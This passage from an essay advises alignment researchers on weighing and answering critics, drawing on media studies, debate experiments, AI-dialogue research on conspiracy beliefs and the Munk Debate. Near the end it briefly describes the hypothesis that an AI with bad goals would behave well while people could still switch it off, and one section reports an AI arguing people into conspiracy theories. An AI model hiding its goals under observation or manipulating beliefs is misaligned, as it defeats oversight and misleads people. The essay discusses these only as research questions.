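Critics don't get media attention in proportion to their expertise. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling searched about 100,000 articles for the names of 386 of the most-cited climate researchers and 386 "contrarians", people they identified with opposition to the scientific consensus on climate change. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the researchers, but in 30 mainstream outlets the two groups appeared almost equally often.

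The 49% figure depends heavily on who was on the list. Many of the contrarians were politicians, journalists or business people, and 162 of them had no publications in the research database. When Petersen and colleagues compared the other 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists, most of the gap disappeared, and the scientists were 38% ahead in the mainstream outlets. That lead is still small, given that the scientists' research had about 7.6 times as many citations.

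The climate scientist Judith Curry was on the contrarian list. In *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’*, Curry (2019) called the study the worst paper she had ever seen in a reputable journal. She objected to grouping politicians with research scientists, and to relying on DeSmog, which she considers a partisan activist website, to decide who was a contrarian. The list also included Scott Denning, who supports the consensus and had gone to a sceptics' conference to defend it.

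Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, conceded some of this. Eight people had qualified for both groups, a few because they had done highly cited climate research, and all eight had been kept in the contrarian group. They had not checked whether the articles praised or attacked the people they mentioned. They also accepted that it would be circular to conclude simply that contrarians get more coverage, given how they had chosen the two groups.

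The study therefore doesn't show that contrarian views get a scientist more coverage, but it does show that people with little research behind them can get a lot of it, so a researcher shouldn't take a critic's media profile as a sign of expertise. It also shows how easily a measure of attention can become a case for silencing people. In a press release that Curry quotes, Petersen said it was time to "stop giving these people visibility". The National Association of Scholars (2019), an American advocacy group, called the list of names a blacklist, and it was later taken down.

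### A thousand people who agree

More people also repeat what famous critics say. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that her method has a serious flaw, or odds of 1 to 4. A critic then reports the flaw, and she thinks he is twice as likely to do so if it is real as if it isn't. Her odds rise to 2 to 4, or 33%. If two more equally reliable critics find the flaw independently, her odds double twice more, to 8 to 4, or 67%.

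Suppose instead that a thousand people share the critic's post without looking at the method. She should stay at 33%, because they would have shared it whether or not he was right.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013) that we shouldn't ignore everyone who got an opinion from someone else. Someone who reads the critic's post may check the method and notice if he is wrong. Suppose a reader would endorse the critique 60% of the time if the flaw is real and 40% of the time if it isn't. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by 1.5, from 2:4 to 3:4, or 43%. This is weaker evidence than an independent critic's endorsement, but much stronger than that of people who only shared the post.

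In "Belief Dependence: How Do the Numbers Count?" (2019), Zach Barnett suggests asking whether, before hearing from a group of people, you should have expected them to agree with each other. If you could have been certain that twenty people would all give the same answer, whatever it was, their agreement counts as no more than one opinion. This can happen even if nobody copied anybody, for instance if they all trained together and read the same forum. The same applies to alignment researchers as much as to their critics, so a forecast doesn't become much more credible when fifty people from three closely connected safety organisations endorse it.

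Even thoughtful people's endorsements can add little evidence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes information cascades, in which people see that many others have endorsed a claim and reasonably trust the crowd over their own judgement. Each person who then joins makes the crowd bigger without adding evidence. Something as arbitrary as the timing of an early post can start a cascade, and a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

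### Experts outside their field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One example in his 2019 paper of that name is the chemist Linus Pauling's claims about vitamin C. Many questions need knowledge from several fields, so almost anyone who answers them trespasses somewhere. Ballantyne thinks this should make people more modest about their answers, but he doesn't think experts must always stay in their own field.

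AI risk involves several fields. Machine learning researchers know the most about how AI systems learn. Economists and political scientists can help judge whether companies will deploy a system they don't fully trust, and soldiers can help judge whether an AI could defeat an army.

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how fast image recognition was improving, but he knew less about the rest of a radiologist's job or how hospitals adopt new tools.

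Alignment researchers take a similar risk when they predict explosive economic growth. Economists have long pointed out that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest. If AI does nine-tenths of the work in an industry instantly, and people do the last tenth as slowly as before, output per worker can rise at most tenfold, because 1 / 0.1 = 10. An alignment researcher may reply, perhaps correctly, that AI will soon do the last tenth too, but she should know the objection before she predicts a growth rate.

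Critics from outside a field are sometimes right. Wegener was a meteorologist when he proposed continental drift, and the outsiders who moved into fields after a star scientist died produced some unusually influential work. So being an outsider is a reason to give a critic's bare opinion less weight, but it doesn't refute his argument.

Even the most famous experts in a field can disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but Hinton and Bengio are now alarmed about advanced AI and LeCun isn't. According to Ball, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

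LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory and later alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, so you might have expected all three to agree. Their disagreement suggests that deep knowledge of neural networks isn't enough to settle the question, which is a reason not to count this as two votes to one.

LeCun also made a famous wrong prediction, this one within his own field. In 2022 he said on the Lex Fridman podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. Hinton overestimated how quickly AI would change a profession and LeCun underestimated language models, but neither mistake is much evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

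### Jacob Coxon and Gary Marcus

Coxon posted his resignation on 8 September 2026, and Forlini (2026) reports that it had more than 150 million views two days later. Lichtenberg compares this with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who helped lead safety research at OpenAI and resigned in May 2024. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and got about a million views.

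Coxon was less senior than Leike but drew about 25 times as many views. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's argument was not obviously different from Leike's. He mostly credits the timing, because by September a majority of Americans had turned against the rapid building of data centres. If he's right, a researcher can learn about the public mood from the number of views, but very little about whether Coxon is correct.

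Coxon's background is more informative. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his reply, Marcus accepts that this experience qualified Coxon to describe what people at those companies believe. Marcus also defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative.

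But Marcus sees less reason to trust people at AI companies on matters outside their technical expertise. He thinks they know nothing about war, even though they are in effect predicting one between humans and machines. He has never seen any of them give a sophisticated account of how a superintelligent AI with a motive to take over would manage to kill everyone.

Marcus is right to separate the two kinds of claim. Several Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon, including Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". They had heard their colleagues talk, so they are useful witnesses to what people at Anthropic think, though colleagues who disagreed may have kept quiet. Their support is much weaker as extra evidence that AI will kill everyone, because they work at the same company and know the same arguments.

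Marcus should face the same test. He is a cognitive scientist who has written about the weaknesses of AI systems for years, so his opinion of what today's systems can do deserves some weight. He isn't an expert on war either, or on investors, although he claims that every warning about extinction leads them to put billions more into AI. His challenge to explain how everyone would die is a good one whoever makes it, and an alignment researcher should be able to answer it.

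Ball complains that journalists hardly asked whether building AI qualifies a person to predict human extinction. They should have asked, but asking what qualifies a person to rule extinction out is just as fair.

### What a signature proves

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning of the dangers, using "safety branding" to court investors, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

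Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Nobel and Turing winners signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Nate Soares, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, also signed, as did Gary Marcus, who calls such predictions fantasies. The signatures therefore can't be evidence about extinction, because the signers disagree completely about it.

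The signatures are better evidence about Anthropic's conduct. By Barnett's test, agreement counts for more when you wouldn't have predicted it, and the signers rarely agree. But they could have signed for quite different reasons. Someone who wants strict AI regulation and someone who wants none can both object to "self-serving regulation", and some signers have founded other AI companies. A single sentence of praise or blame can't show which of its claims each signer had in mind.

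The signers' prizes vary in relevance too. Three signers won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, which is weak evidence that they understand AI companies. Oliver Hart won his Nobel prize for work on contracts, which is more relevant to whether a company will keep its promises. Geoffrey Irving and Stephen Casper research AI safety, so a researcher would probably learn more by asking either of them for his reasons than by counting the signers' prizes.

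*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signers on the evening of 19 November, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November. So more than half signed after the first famous names were public. Some may have studied Anthropic's record carefully and others trusted the names, but the list doesn't show who did which. It also leaves out everyone who read the statement and decided not to sign.

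The same caution applies to lists that alignment researchers like better. In a July copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list, only 70 of the 1,134 signers had left a public comment, and 533 of the signers worked at Anthropic. If signatures alone could settle the matter, hundreds of employees asking for the means to slow AI down would count in Anthropic's favour.

It is even slightly unclear what everyone agreed to. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that is missing from the version on the statement's website. The quoted line may come from an earlier draft, and the two versions make much the same complaint.

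The institute also gives evidence that people can check. It cites Anthropic's decision in 2026 to abandon its promise to pause unsafe development, and the company's disclosure to investors that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. These facts support parts of the accusation even without the signatures. But neither these facts nor a thousand signatures can settle whether Anthropic makes the world less safe, because that also depends on what its rivals would do without it.

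### Which critics get an answer

Researchers tend to answer the critics they hear about most. Suppose people publish 100 critiques of a researcher's field in a year. Ten are good and ten become famous, and fame has nothing to do with quality. On average, only one of the famous critiques will be good. If she answers only the famous ones, she will on average write nine replies to weak critiques and leave nine good ones unanswered.

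After a year of this, she will probably expect the next critique to be poor. She would be right about nine in ten critiques picked at random, but badly wrong about one that a careful colleague had recommended, and she may now be too tired of critics to read it properly. This criticism fatigue can also make her lump critics together, as if they had all made the same mistakes.

Answering a weak argument can also make a stronger version of it easier to dismiss. Suppose a researcher has spent a month replying to people who say AI can't be dangerous because it has no feelings. When someone asks, with good evidence, whether AI systems will have stable goals at all, the question may sound like the same objection. Critics also learn from which posts she answers. If she answers exaggerated posts and ignores careful ones, some careful critics will start to exaggerate, and others will give up.

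### Reading without names

She can correct for some of this by asking a colleague to remove the author's name, employer and number of followers from a critique before she reads it. She then writes down which arguments seem sound and how much they change her credence before she looks at the name. If the name makes her want to change her assessment, she should be able to say what in the author's record justifies the change.

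Reading this way won't help if she only reads famous critiques. She could set aside two hours a month for a critique that few people have seen, and ask someone who disagrees with her to choose it. That would take 24 hours a year, less than the working week she would have spent on a single long reply.

The colleague who chooses will have biases too, and it's often hard to hide who wrote something. Huber and colleagues could hide the author because nobody had posted the paper online, but most critiques of AI research are public, and regular readers may recognise a well-known writer's style. Reading without names also only helps the researcher decide what to believe. A critic's fame does matter when she decides whether to reply in public, because that depends partly on how many people have heard the criticism.

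Some critiques also lose most of their value when they are anonymous. Coxon's post is useful mainly because he had worked at both companies. Without his name and employers, it would be a stranger's guess about what people at AI companies believe.

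## When is it worth answering a critic in public?

A researcher can have good reason to answer a critic who will never change his mind, because other people will read the exchange. If 2,000 undecided people follow it and her reply helps one in fifty of them notice a mistake in the critique, she has helped 40 people. But her reply may also send new readers to the critique, and she could be the one who is wrong.

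### When nobody answers

In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six experiments on how to answer people who deny well-established science. Five were about a vaccine against "dysomeria", an invented disease, and one was about climate change. The 1,773 participants first heard or read an interview with a science denier. In one version, a Mr Miller argued that nobody can expect people to take the vaccine until it is 100% safe.

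Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no reply to the denier. In the second, an advocate for science corrected the facts, for instance by describing the vaccine's safety record. In the third, the advocate exposed the denier's technique, explaining that Mr Miller had set an impossible expectation, since no medical product, not even aspirin, is 100% safe. The fourth group got both kinds of rebuttal.

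The denier did the most damage when nobody answered, leaving people's attitudes and intentions roughly half a standard deviation worse than when an advocate replied. Correcting the facts and exposing the technique worked about equally well, and doing both brought no clear extra benefit, so an advocate can use whichever she is better at. The facts differ by subject, but deniers use the same few techniques on many subjects, such as citing fake experts or picking only the convenient evidence.

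Schmid and Betsch found no sign that rebuttals backfire, even among American conservatives or people who distrusted vaccines. Deniers who went unanswered swayed both groups more than they swayed other people, and in several comparisons rebuttals also helped these groups more.

A reply usually limited the damage but didn't undo it. In five of the six experiments, people tended to end up less favourable to vaccination or climate action than they had been at the start, even after hearing the advocate. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise advocates to take part if a debate will go ahead anyway, but to stay away if their refusal would cancel it.

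Everyone in these experiments had already met the denier, so the results can't tell a researcher what happens when her reply brings a critique new readers. Suppose a misleading critique has 1,000 readers. It makes each reader's view 10 points less accurate on some scale if nobody answers, and 4 points less accurate if somebody does. If the reply attracts no new readers, it cuts the total damage from 10,000 points to 4,000. If it brings in another 2,000 people, who read both the critique and the reply, the total is

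3,000 × 4 = 12,000 points,

which is worse than silence. With these numbers, she should reply only if she expects to bring in fewer than 1,500 new readers.

### From vaccines to AI risk

Schmid and Betsch could count a shift towards vaccination as an improvement because the evidence for vaccines is overwhelming. Experts still disagree about AI risk, so a researcher who wins over an audience may make its views less accurate. If the critic is right, it is good that her reply brings him more readers.

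Exposing a critic's techniques is also riskier when the question is open. An alignment researcher might accuse a sceptic of impossible expectations for demanding proof of a catastrophe before taking any precautions, and the sceptic could accuse her of the same for demanding proof that an AI system is safe. They disagree about how much evidence people should need before they act. Naming a technique doesn't settle that, and it can make an honest critic look like a fraud. Correcting a specific factual mistake suits an open question much better, because readers can check the correction whatever they think about extinction.

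The experiments still give her some reason to answer a widely read critique. People who hear only one side of a debate tend to move towards it, and there is no obvious reason debates about AI should be an exception.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether facts can change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists used to doubt. They recruited 2,190 believers, who each described a theory and the evidence for it, then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. When the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, belief fell by about 20% on average, compared with 1% to 3% among people who discussed something else. In the first of two experiments, the researchers asked again after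 ten days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly.

There were several possible explanations. People might have trusted a machine to be neutral, or enjoyed a patient conversation, or simply found the arguments good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the dialogue at a time:

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
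|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief (about half the words) | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the original. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The experiments were too small to detect modest differences, so conversation or a friendly tone may still help a little.

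Arguments from an AI seem to persuade people even when they think a human is making them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 955 people. Those who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could do as well if they had comparable evidence to offer. Few people have that for every theory a stranger might name, but an alignment researcher may have it for critiques of her own work.

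The method has worked on some very entrenched beliefs. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a substantial reduction in an experiment with 1,224 people who held such theories. By contrast, weeks of argument barely moved the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, perhaps because they had already studied the best arguments on the other side. In *Just the Facts*, people who had heard counterarguments before and found them weak also moved somewhat less.

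There is also less evidence to supply about AI risk than about the moon landing. A closer comparison might be an event so recent that little is known about it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports on conversations people had with an AI in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points more than it did after conversations about an unrelated topic, and by about 6 points more than it did when people read a list of the known facts. In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and more on pointing out how much was still unknown.

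A month or two later, Costello and colleagues asked the participants about different events, with mixed results. People from the Trump dialogues were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. People from the Kirk dialogues were as suspicious as everyone else about a mass shooting in Michigan, although their general belief in conspiracies was slightly lower.

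An AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a theory with people who were unsure about it. A model without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. A standard model told to use only accurate arguments raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

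So a speaker who sways an audience isn't necessarily right, particularly if nobody checks her claims. Holding both sides to accurate claims gives the truth an advantage, which is a reason to prefer exchanges in which readers can look things up. But accurate claims can still mislead people, since the 4.6 points came mostly from true statements supporting theories that were nearly all false. An honest researcher can do the same if she mentions only the experiments that support her view.

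### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four well-known scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a sold-out hall in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

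Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the final result as a 3-point swing against the motion, which would take support from 67% to 64% and makes LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Before the debate, 33% of the audience opposed the motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. An early count had put support at 61%.

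Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The swing would also have been 3 points if 10% had moved against the motion and 7% in favour.

It is even possible that nobody changed their mind. Imagine an audience of 1,000, with 670 people for the motion and 330 against. If 60% of the supporters answer the email and 68% of the opponents do, the second vote is 402 to 224, and

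402 / (402 + 224) = 64%.

Supporters of the motion have little reason to be discouraged by this vote, and opponents have little reason to celebrate it.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who agreed with the motion, thought the speakers had often talked past one another. LeCun suggested there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to an outsider saying that fires rarely spread through a whole city. The fire chief still has to treat such a fire as a serious danger, because her work is part of the reason it rarely happens.

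The speakers also spent a lot of time on how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. All four speakers and the moderator kept digressing to what governments should do. Mitchell argued that even discussing extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Byrnes replies that this assumes the motion is false, since a substantial chance of extinction would deserve attention even if other problems were serious too.

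Byrnes's disagreement with LeCun is mostly technical. LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays obedient, while Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce an AI with goals of its own. An argument about whether the design would work could change either man's view of the risk, but it is hard to make on stage in a few minutes.

### Reasons to stay away

The philosopher Neil Levy defends some refusals to give people a platform by arguing that an invitation to speak is higher-order evidence. If a respected institution invites someone, the audience can reasonably infer that well-informed people think the speaker is worth hearing. The invitation still counts in the speaker's favour even if an opponent refutes everything he says. A well-known researcher who agrees to debate a critic may give the critic the same kind of support.

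Organisers can partly correct a misleading signal by warning viewers about it. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television discussions about vaccination. Warning viewers beforehand that such programmes can make a fringe view look as well supported as the scientific consensus reduced the deniers' influence. Seating five advocates opposite one denier, instead of three opposite three, didn't detectably reduce it. The participants were highly educated, so Schmid and colleagues are cautious about whether the warning would work as well with everyone.

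For AI risk, the honest warning would be that experts disagree. Bengio and LeCun are on opposite sides, so a debate with two speakers on each side doesn't badly misrepresent the field. Sceptics could also have used Levy's argument against alignment researchers when the field was still on the fringe. If sceptics had refused to appear with alignment researchers for that reason, many people would have heard the case for worrying about AI later or not at all.

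Refusing to appear can be a signal too. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the researcher has a good answer to a critique. He expects her to reply 60% of the time if she has one and 20% of the time if she doesn't. If she says nothing, the chance that she has a good answer falls to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%.

But suppose he knows that she rarely replies to critics, doing so 5% of the time when she has a good answer and 2% when she doesn't. Her silence then lowers the chance that she has a good answer only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.98), or 49%. A researcher who says publicly that she answers very few critics will therefore lose much less credibility each time she stays silent. She would lose more if she answered every weak critique and then didn't answer a strong one.

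Another reason to stay away is that a false claim takes less time to make than to refute. Costello, Pennycook and Rand noted in 2024 that committed believers in a conspiracy theory often have long lists of evidence, which can leave sceptics outmatched. The problem is worst in a live debate, where a critic can make ten claims in two minutes and then point out that his opponent has answered only three.

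A researcher doesn't have to answer every claim a critic makes. In *Just the Facts*, the brief version of the dialogue made about a third fewer factual claims and worked about as well. Schmid and Betsch found that most arguments against vaccines concern just five topics, so advocates can prepare for most of them in advance. Critiques of AI risk are repetitive too. The researcher could say which claim the critic's conclusion depends on and spend her time answering that one.

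Live debates also reward people for being quick, likeable and sure of themselves. Byrnes thought that both sides in Toronto made real arguments but also played on the audience's feelings, which may win votes but is a poor way to find the truth. Another supporter of the motion suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal of the danger had made LeCun look moderate by comparison, which would have helped him regardless of how good his arguments were.

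Live debates reach people who would never read a technical reply. That is a better defence of them than the finding by Costello and colleagues that people changed their minds just as much when the researchers called the exchange a debate. Each participant in that study was typing alone, with no audience to impress and no opponent trying to look good at their expense. Organisers can also make live debates more useful with a clearer motion. If the Toronto audience had voted on whether AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, then to oppose the motion, LeCun would have had to say how likely people are to solve the problem, not just that it is solvable.

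### Choosing how to reply

A written reply is usually the best choice when a critique makes specific claims and has reached people whose decisions matter. The researcher has time to check her facts, readers can check them too, and she can concede a point without losing the audience's support. One reply is often enough, since a single tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation in the experiments. It should answer what the critic actually wrote, and it can be short.

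A live debate makes more sense for a researcher if it will go ahead without her and most of the audience is new to the subject. She should ask for a motion that includes a date and a probability, and for a moderator who will keep the speakers to it. She should also judge honestly whether she debates well. Someone who knows less about AI but can explain one argument clearly under pressure may be a better choice.

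A researcher who mainly wants to learn from a critic should talk to him privately. He may have found a bug, or he may be more willing to admit a mistake when nobody is watching. Peter Johnson's corrections to the *AI 2027* model didn't depend on a public dispute. Onlookers learn nothing from a private conversation, so she should publish any correction that results.

A researcher can reasonably leave a critique alone if hardly anyone has seen it, if nobody's decisions depend on it, or if someone else has already answered it well. In the vaccine experiments, the advocate's replies helped even though he was a stranger to the participants. A colleague with more time or patience can often reply for her, unless the critic has asked about something only she knows, such as why she left some results out of her paper.

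## What are the signs that a disagreement has become unproductive?

Whether a researcher should keep answering a critic depends on how likely another round is to change what she does, and she can only guess at that. Some features of an exchange can improve her guess, but each can also lead her to walk away from a critic who is right.

### Signs in the conversation

The best numbers come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters give a "delta" to a challenger who changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae et al., 2016) studied discussions from 2013 to 2015. In those with at least ten replies from challengers, about 70% of posters never gave a delta, although they had come to the forum accepting that they might be wrong.

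Challengers who went back and forth with the poster a little did better than those who replied once. But of those who replied five times, only about one in 3,000 succeeded, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. (If 2% of such challengers normally succeeded, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 129 attempts.)

These figures have a selection problem, because the posters still arguing after five replies are those the earlier replies didn't persuade. Suppose 40 of 100 posters are open to a challenger's argument, each reply persuades half of those still open, and the other 60 will never change their minds. The success rate then falls from 20% on the first reply to about 4% on the fourth, although nobody has become more stubborn. Tan and colleagues make no claims about causes. A researcher therefore can't conclude that long arguments harden people, but she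 can expect that someone unmoved after five replies probably won't be persuaded by a sixth.

A researcher can check this sign by counting messages, but the count means less in a technical dispute. ChangeMyView comments are usually about subjects anyone can discuss, such as speed limits, whereas two forecasters comparing statistical models may need five messages just to find out what each means by "progress". A stalled exchange also doesn't show that nobody else could persuade the critic. ChangeMyView posters were more likely to change their minds when more people challenged them, up to a point, but several challengers who joined the same line of argument did worse than one alone. A colleague with a different argument might therefore succeed where the researcher has failed.

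Another possible sign is growing hostility. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) collected 1,270 conversations between Wikipedia editors that began politely, and paired each one that ended in a personal attack with one from the same discussion page that stayed civil. Conversations were more likely to end in an attack if they opened with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you", and more likely to stay civil if they opened with thanks, a greeting or a hedge such as "I think".

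Given only the first comment and reply, a computer model using such cues correctly picked the conversation that would turn hostile in 61.6% of cases, and volunteers did so in 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study shows only a correlation, so a researcher who adds "I think" to an angry message may not prevent hostility.

Newer models for predicting attacks process the whole conversation as it develops, but they still raise many false alarms. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on ChangeMyView. The most accurate model classified 71% of conversations correctly. It flagged 76% of those that ended in an attack, but also 34% of those that didn't.

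People seem to be better than models at recognising tension that will pass. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, asked nine volunteers to read conversations one comment at a time and raise an alarm if they expected an attack. After some practice, the volunteers wrongly flagged 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the best model on the same sample, but they caught only 56% of the attacks. The model's estimate of the danger fell after the next comment in 61% of the cases where the model had raised an alarm, compared with only 24% of the cases where a volunteer had.

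In these tests, half the conversations ended in an attack. If only 5% of a researcher's exchanges do, and she is as good at this as the volunteers, the chance that an alarm is correct is

0.05 × 0.556 / (0.05 × 0.556 + 0.95 × 0.156) = 16%.

A researcher would usually be wrong to leave a debate at the first sign of tension. She could wait for one more message to see whether the critic calms down.

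A disagreement can be hostile and still be productive, because a rude critic can find a bug. It can also stay polite without either person changing position, as happened in an eleven-comment ChangeMyView exchange about an investment scheme that shares its payouts among the surviving members.

### Signs in the argument

An argument has probably stalled if nobody has said anything new since the last round. The ChangeMyView data give some support to this. Tan and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful replies on similar points and found that the successful ones shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post. This suggests that they introduced new information or a new perspective, though different words can express the same idea.

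To check for new arguments, a researcher can keep a list of the claims each side has made and add to it after each round. If two rounds add nothing, she has a reason to stop. But she should also mark which claims have been answered, because a critic may be repeating himself because she keeps answering something else. Richard Garwin complained in 1975 that Joseph Weber was doing this, and most physicists came to agree with Garwin.

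Another sign is that the two sides don't disagree about anything they will soon observe. A researcher can check this by asking the critic for his probability of some specific event and comparing it with her own. The event has to happen soon enough to affect a decision. If she is choosing a project for the next two years, a disagreement about economic growth in the 2060s doesn't help her. This sign can mislead too, because there may be a testable difference that neither of them has thought of yet. Physicists argued about whether particles carry hidden instructions for nearly thirty years before John Bell found a test.

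A third sign comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wrote in 1970 about how scientists protect their theories. He thought that supporters of a research programme won't give up its core ideas, so when a prediction fails, they change one of the supporting assumptions instead. He called the programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away the failures.

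In the nineteenth century, astronomers saw that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, so they supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they supposed that another planet, Vulcan, was close to the Sun. Nobody could confirm that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

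A researcher can test a revised view by asking what it predicts that the old one didn't. Suppose a sceptic says that AI will never write a good proof and, once it does, says that writing proofs never required intelligence. His new position is testable if he names tasks that do require intelligence and predicts that AI will fail at them for five years. Otherwise, further debate about proofs is unlikely to achieve much. The same applies to a worried forecaster who postpones a predicted date each time it passes.

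Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and that scientists may reasonably stay with one. Neural networks, for example, looked like a poor bet for most of the 1970s but later succeeded. As Biddle and Leuschner note, Lakatos also thought that scientists need rules about which paths to follow and which to avoid, or the number of anomalies would confuse them. Repeated patches to a position are therefore a better reason to stop arguing with someone for now than to conclude that he is wrong.

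The standard of evidence may also shift during the argument, as when someone asks for a demonstration, gets one, and then asks for a different kind. The easiest check is for both people to write down beforehand which result would count and how much it would change their minds. They can still have good reasons to change the standard afterwards. For example, a sceptic is right to stop trusting a test score if the model saw the questions during training, but he should then be equally suspicious of similar tests that the model failed.

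### When alignment researchers move the bar

Both alignment researchers and their critics change the terms of their predictions, though each side sometimes talks as if only the other does. Yudkowsky made a small change of this kind when he dropped the open-source condition from his Mathematical Olympiad forecast. This was harmless because he did it years before anyone knew the result. If he had waited until closed systems reached the gold standard in 2025, Christiano could fairly have objected.

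Another case is harder to judge. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, later one of the founders of Mechanize, argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had once seen getting human values into a form a computer could use as a large part of the alignment problem. He wrote that GPT-4 could now judge everyday outcomes about as well as most people, so they should count this as good news. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had misread them, and that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. The old essays seem vague enough to support either reading. Researchers who want to avoid this sort of argument should say now which achievements would make them less worried.

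Some of the field's central claims can't be tested soon. Many alignment researchers think that an AI with bad goals would behave well for as long as people could still switch it off. If they are right, we would learn little from years of good behaviour about what it would do later. Mechanize's founders have a point when they complain that such predictions are unfalsifiable. The prediction could still be true, and parts of it are testable, such as whether today's models behave differently when they think nobody is watching.

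But if no test result in the next five years would lower the estimate of a researcher who holds this view, she should say so, and she shouldn't invite a critic to spend months arguing about test results. She also shouldn't count bad behaviour in a test as strong evidence of danger while giving good behaviour no weight, because if one result would raise her estimate, the opposite result has to lower it at least a little.

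### Misunderstanding or deep disagreement?

When two people keep repeating the same arguments, they may simply have misunderstood each other. They can clear up a misunderstanding by taking turns restating each other's view until each accepts the other's summary, as the worried and sceptical forecasters had to do on their calls. If the disagreement shrinks, it was at least partly a misunderstanding. Otherwise, it may be what philosophers call a deep disagreement.

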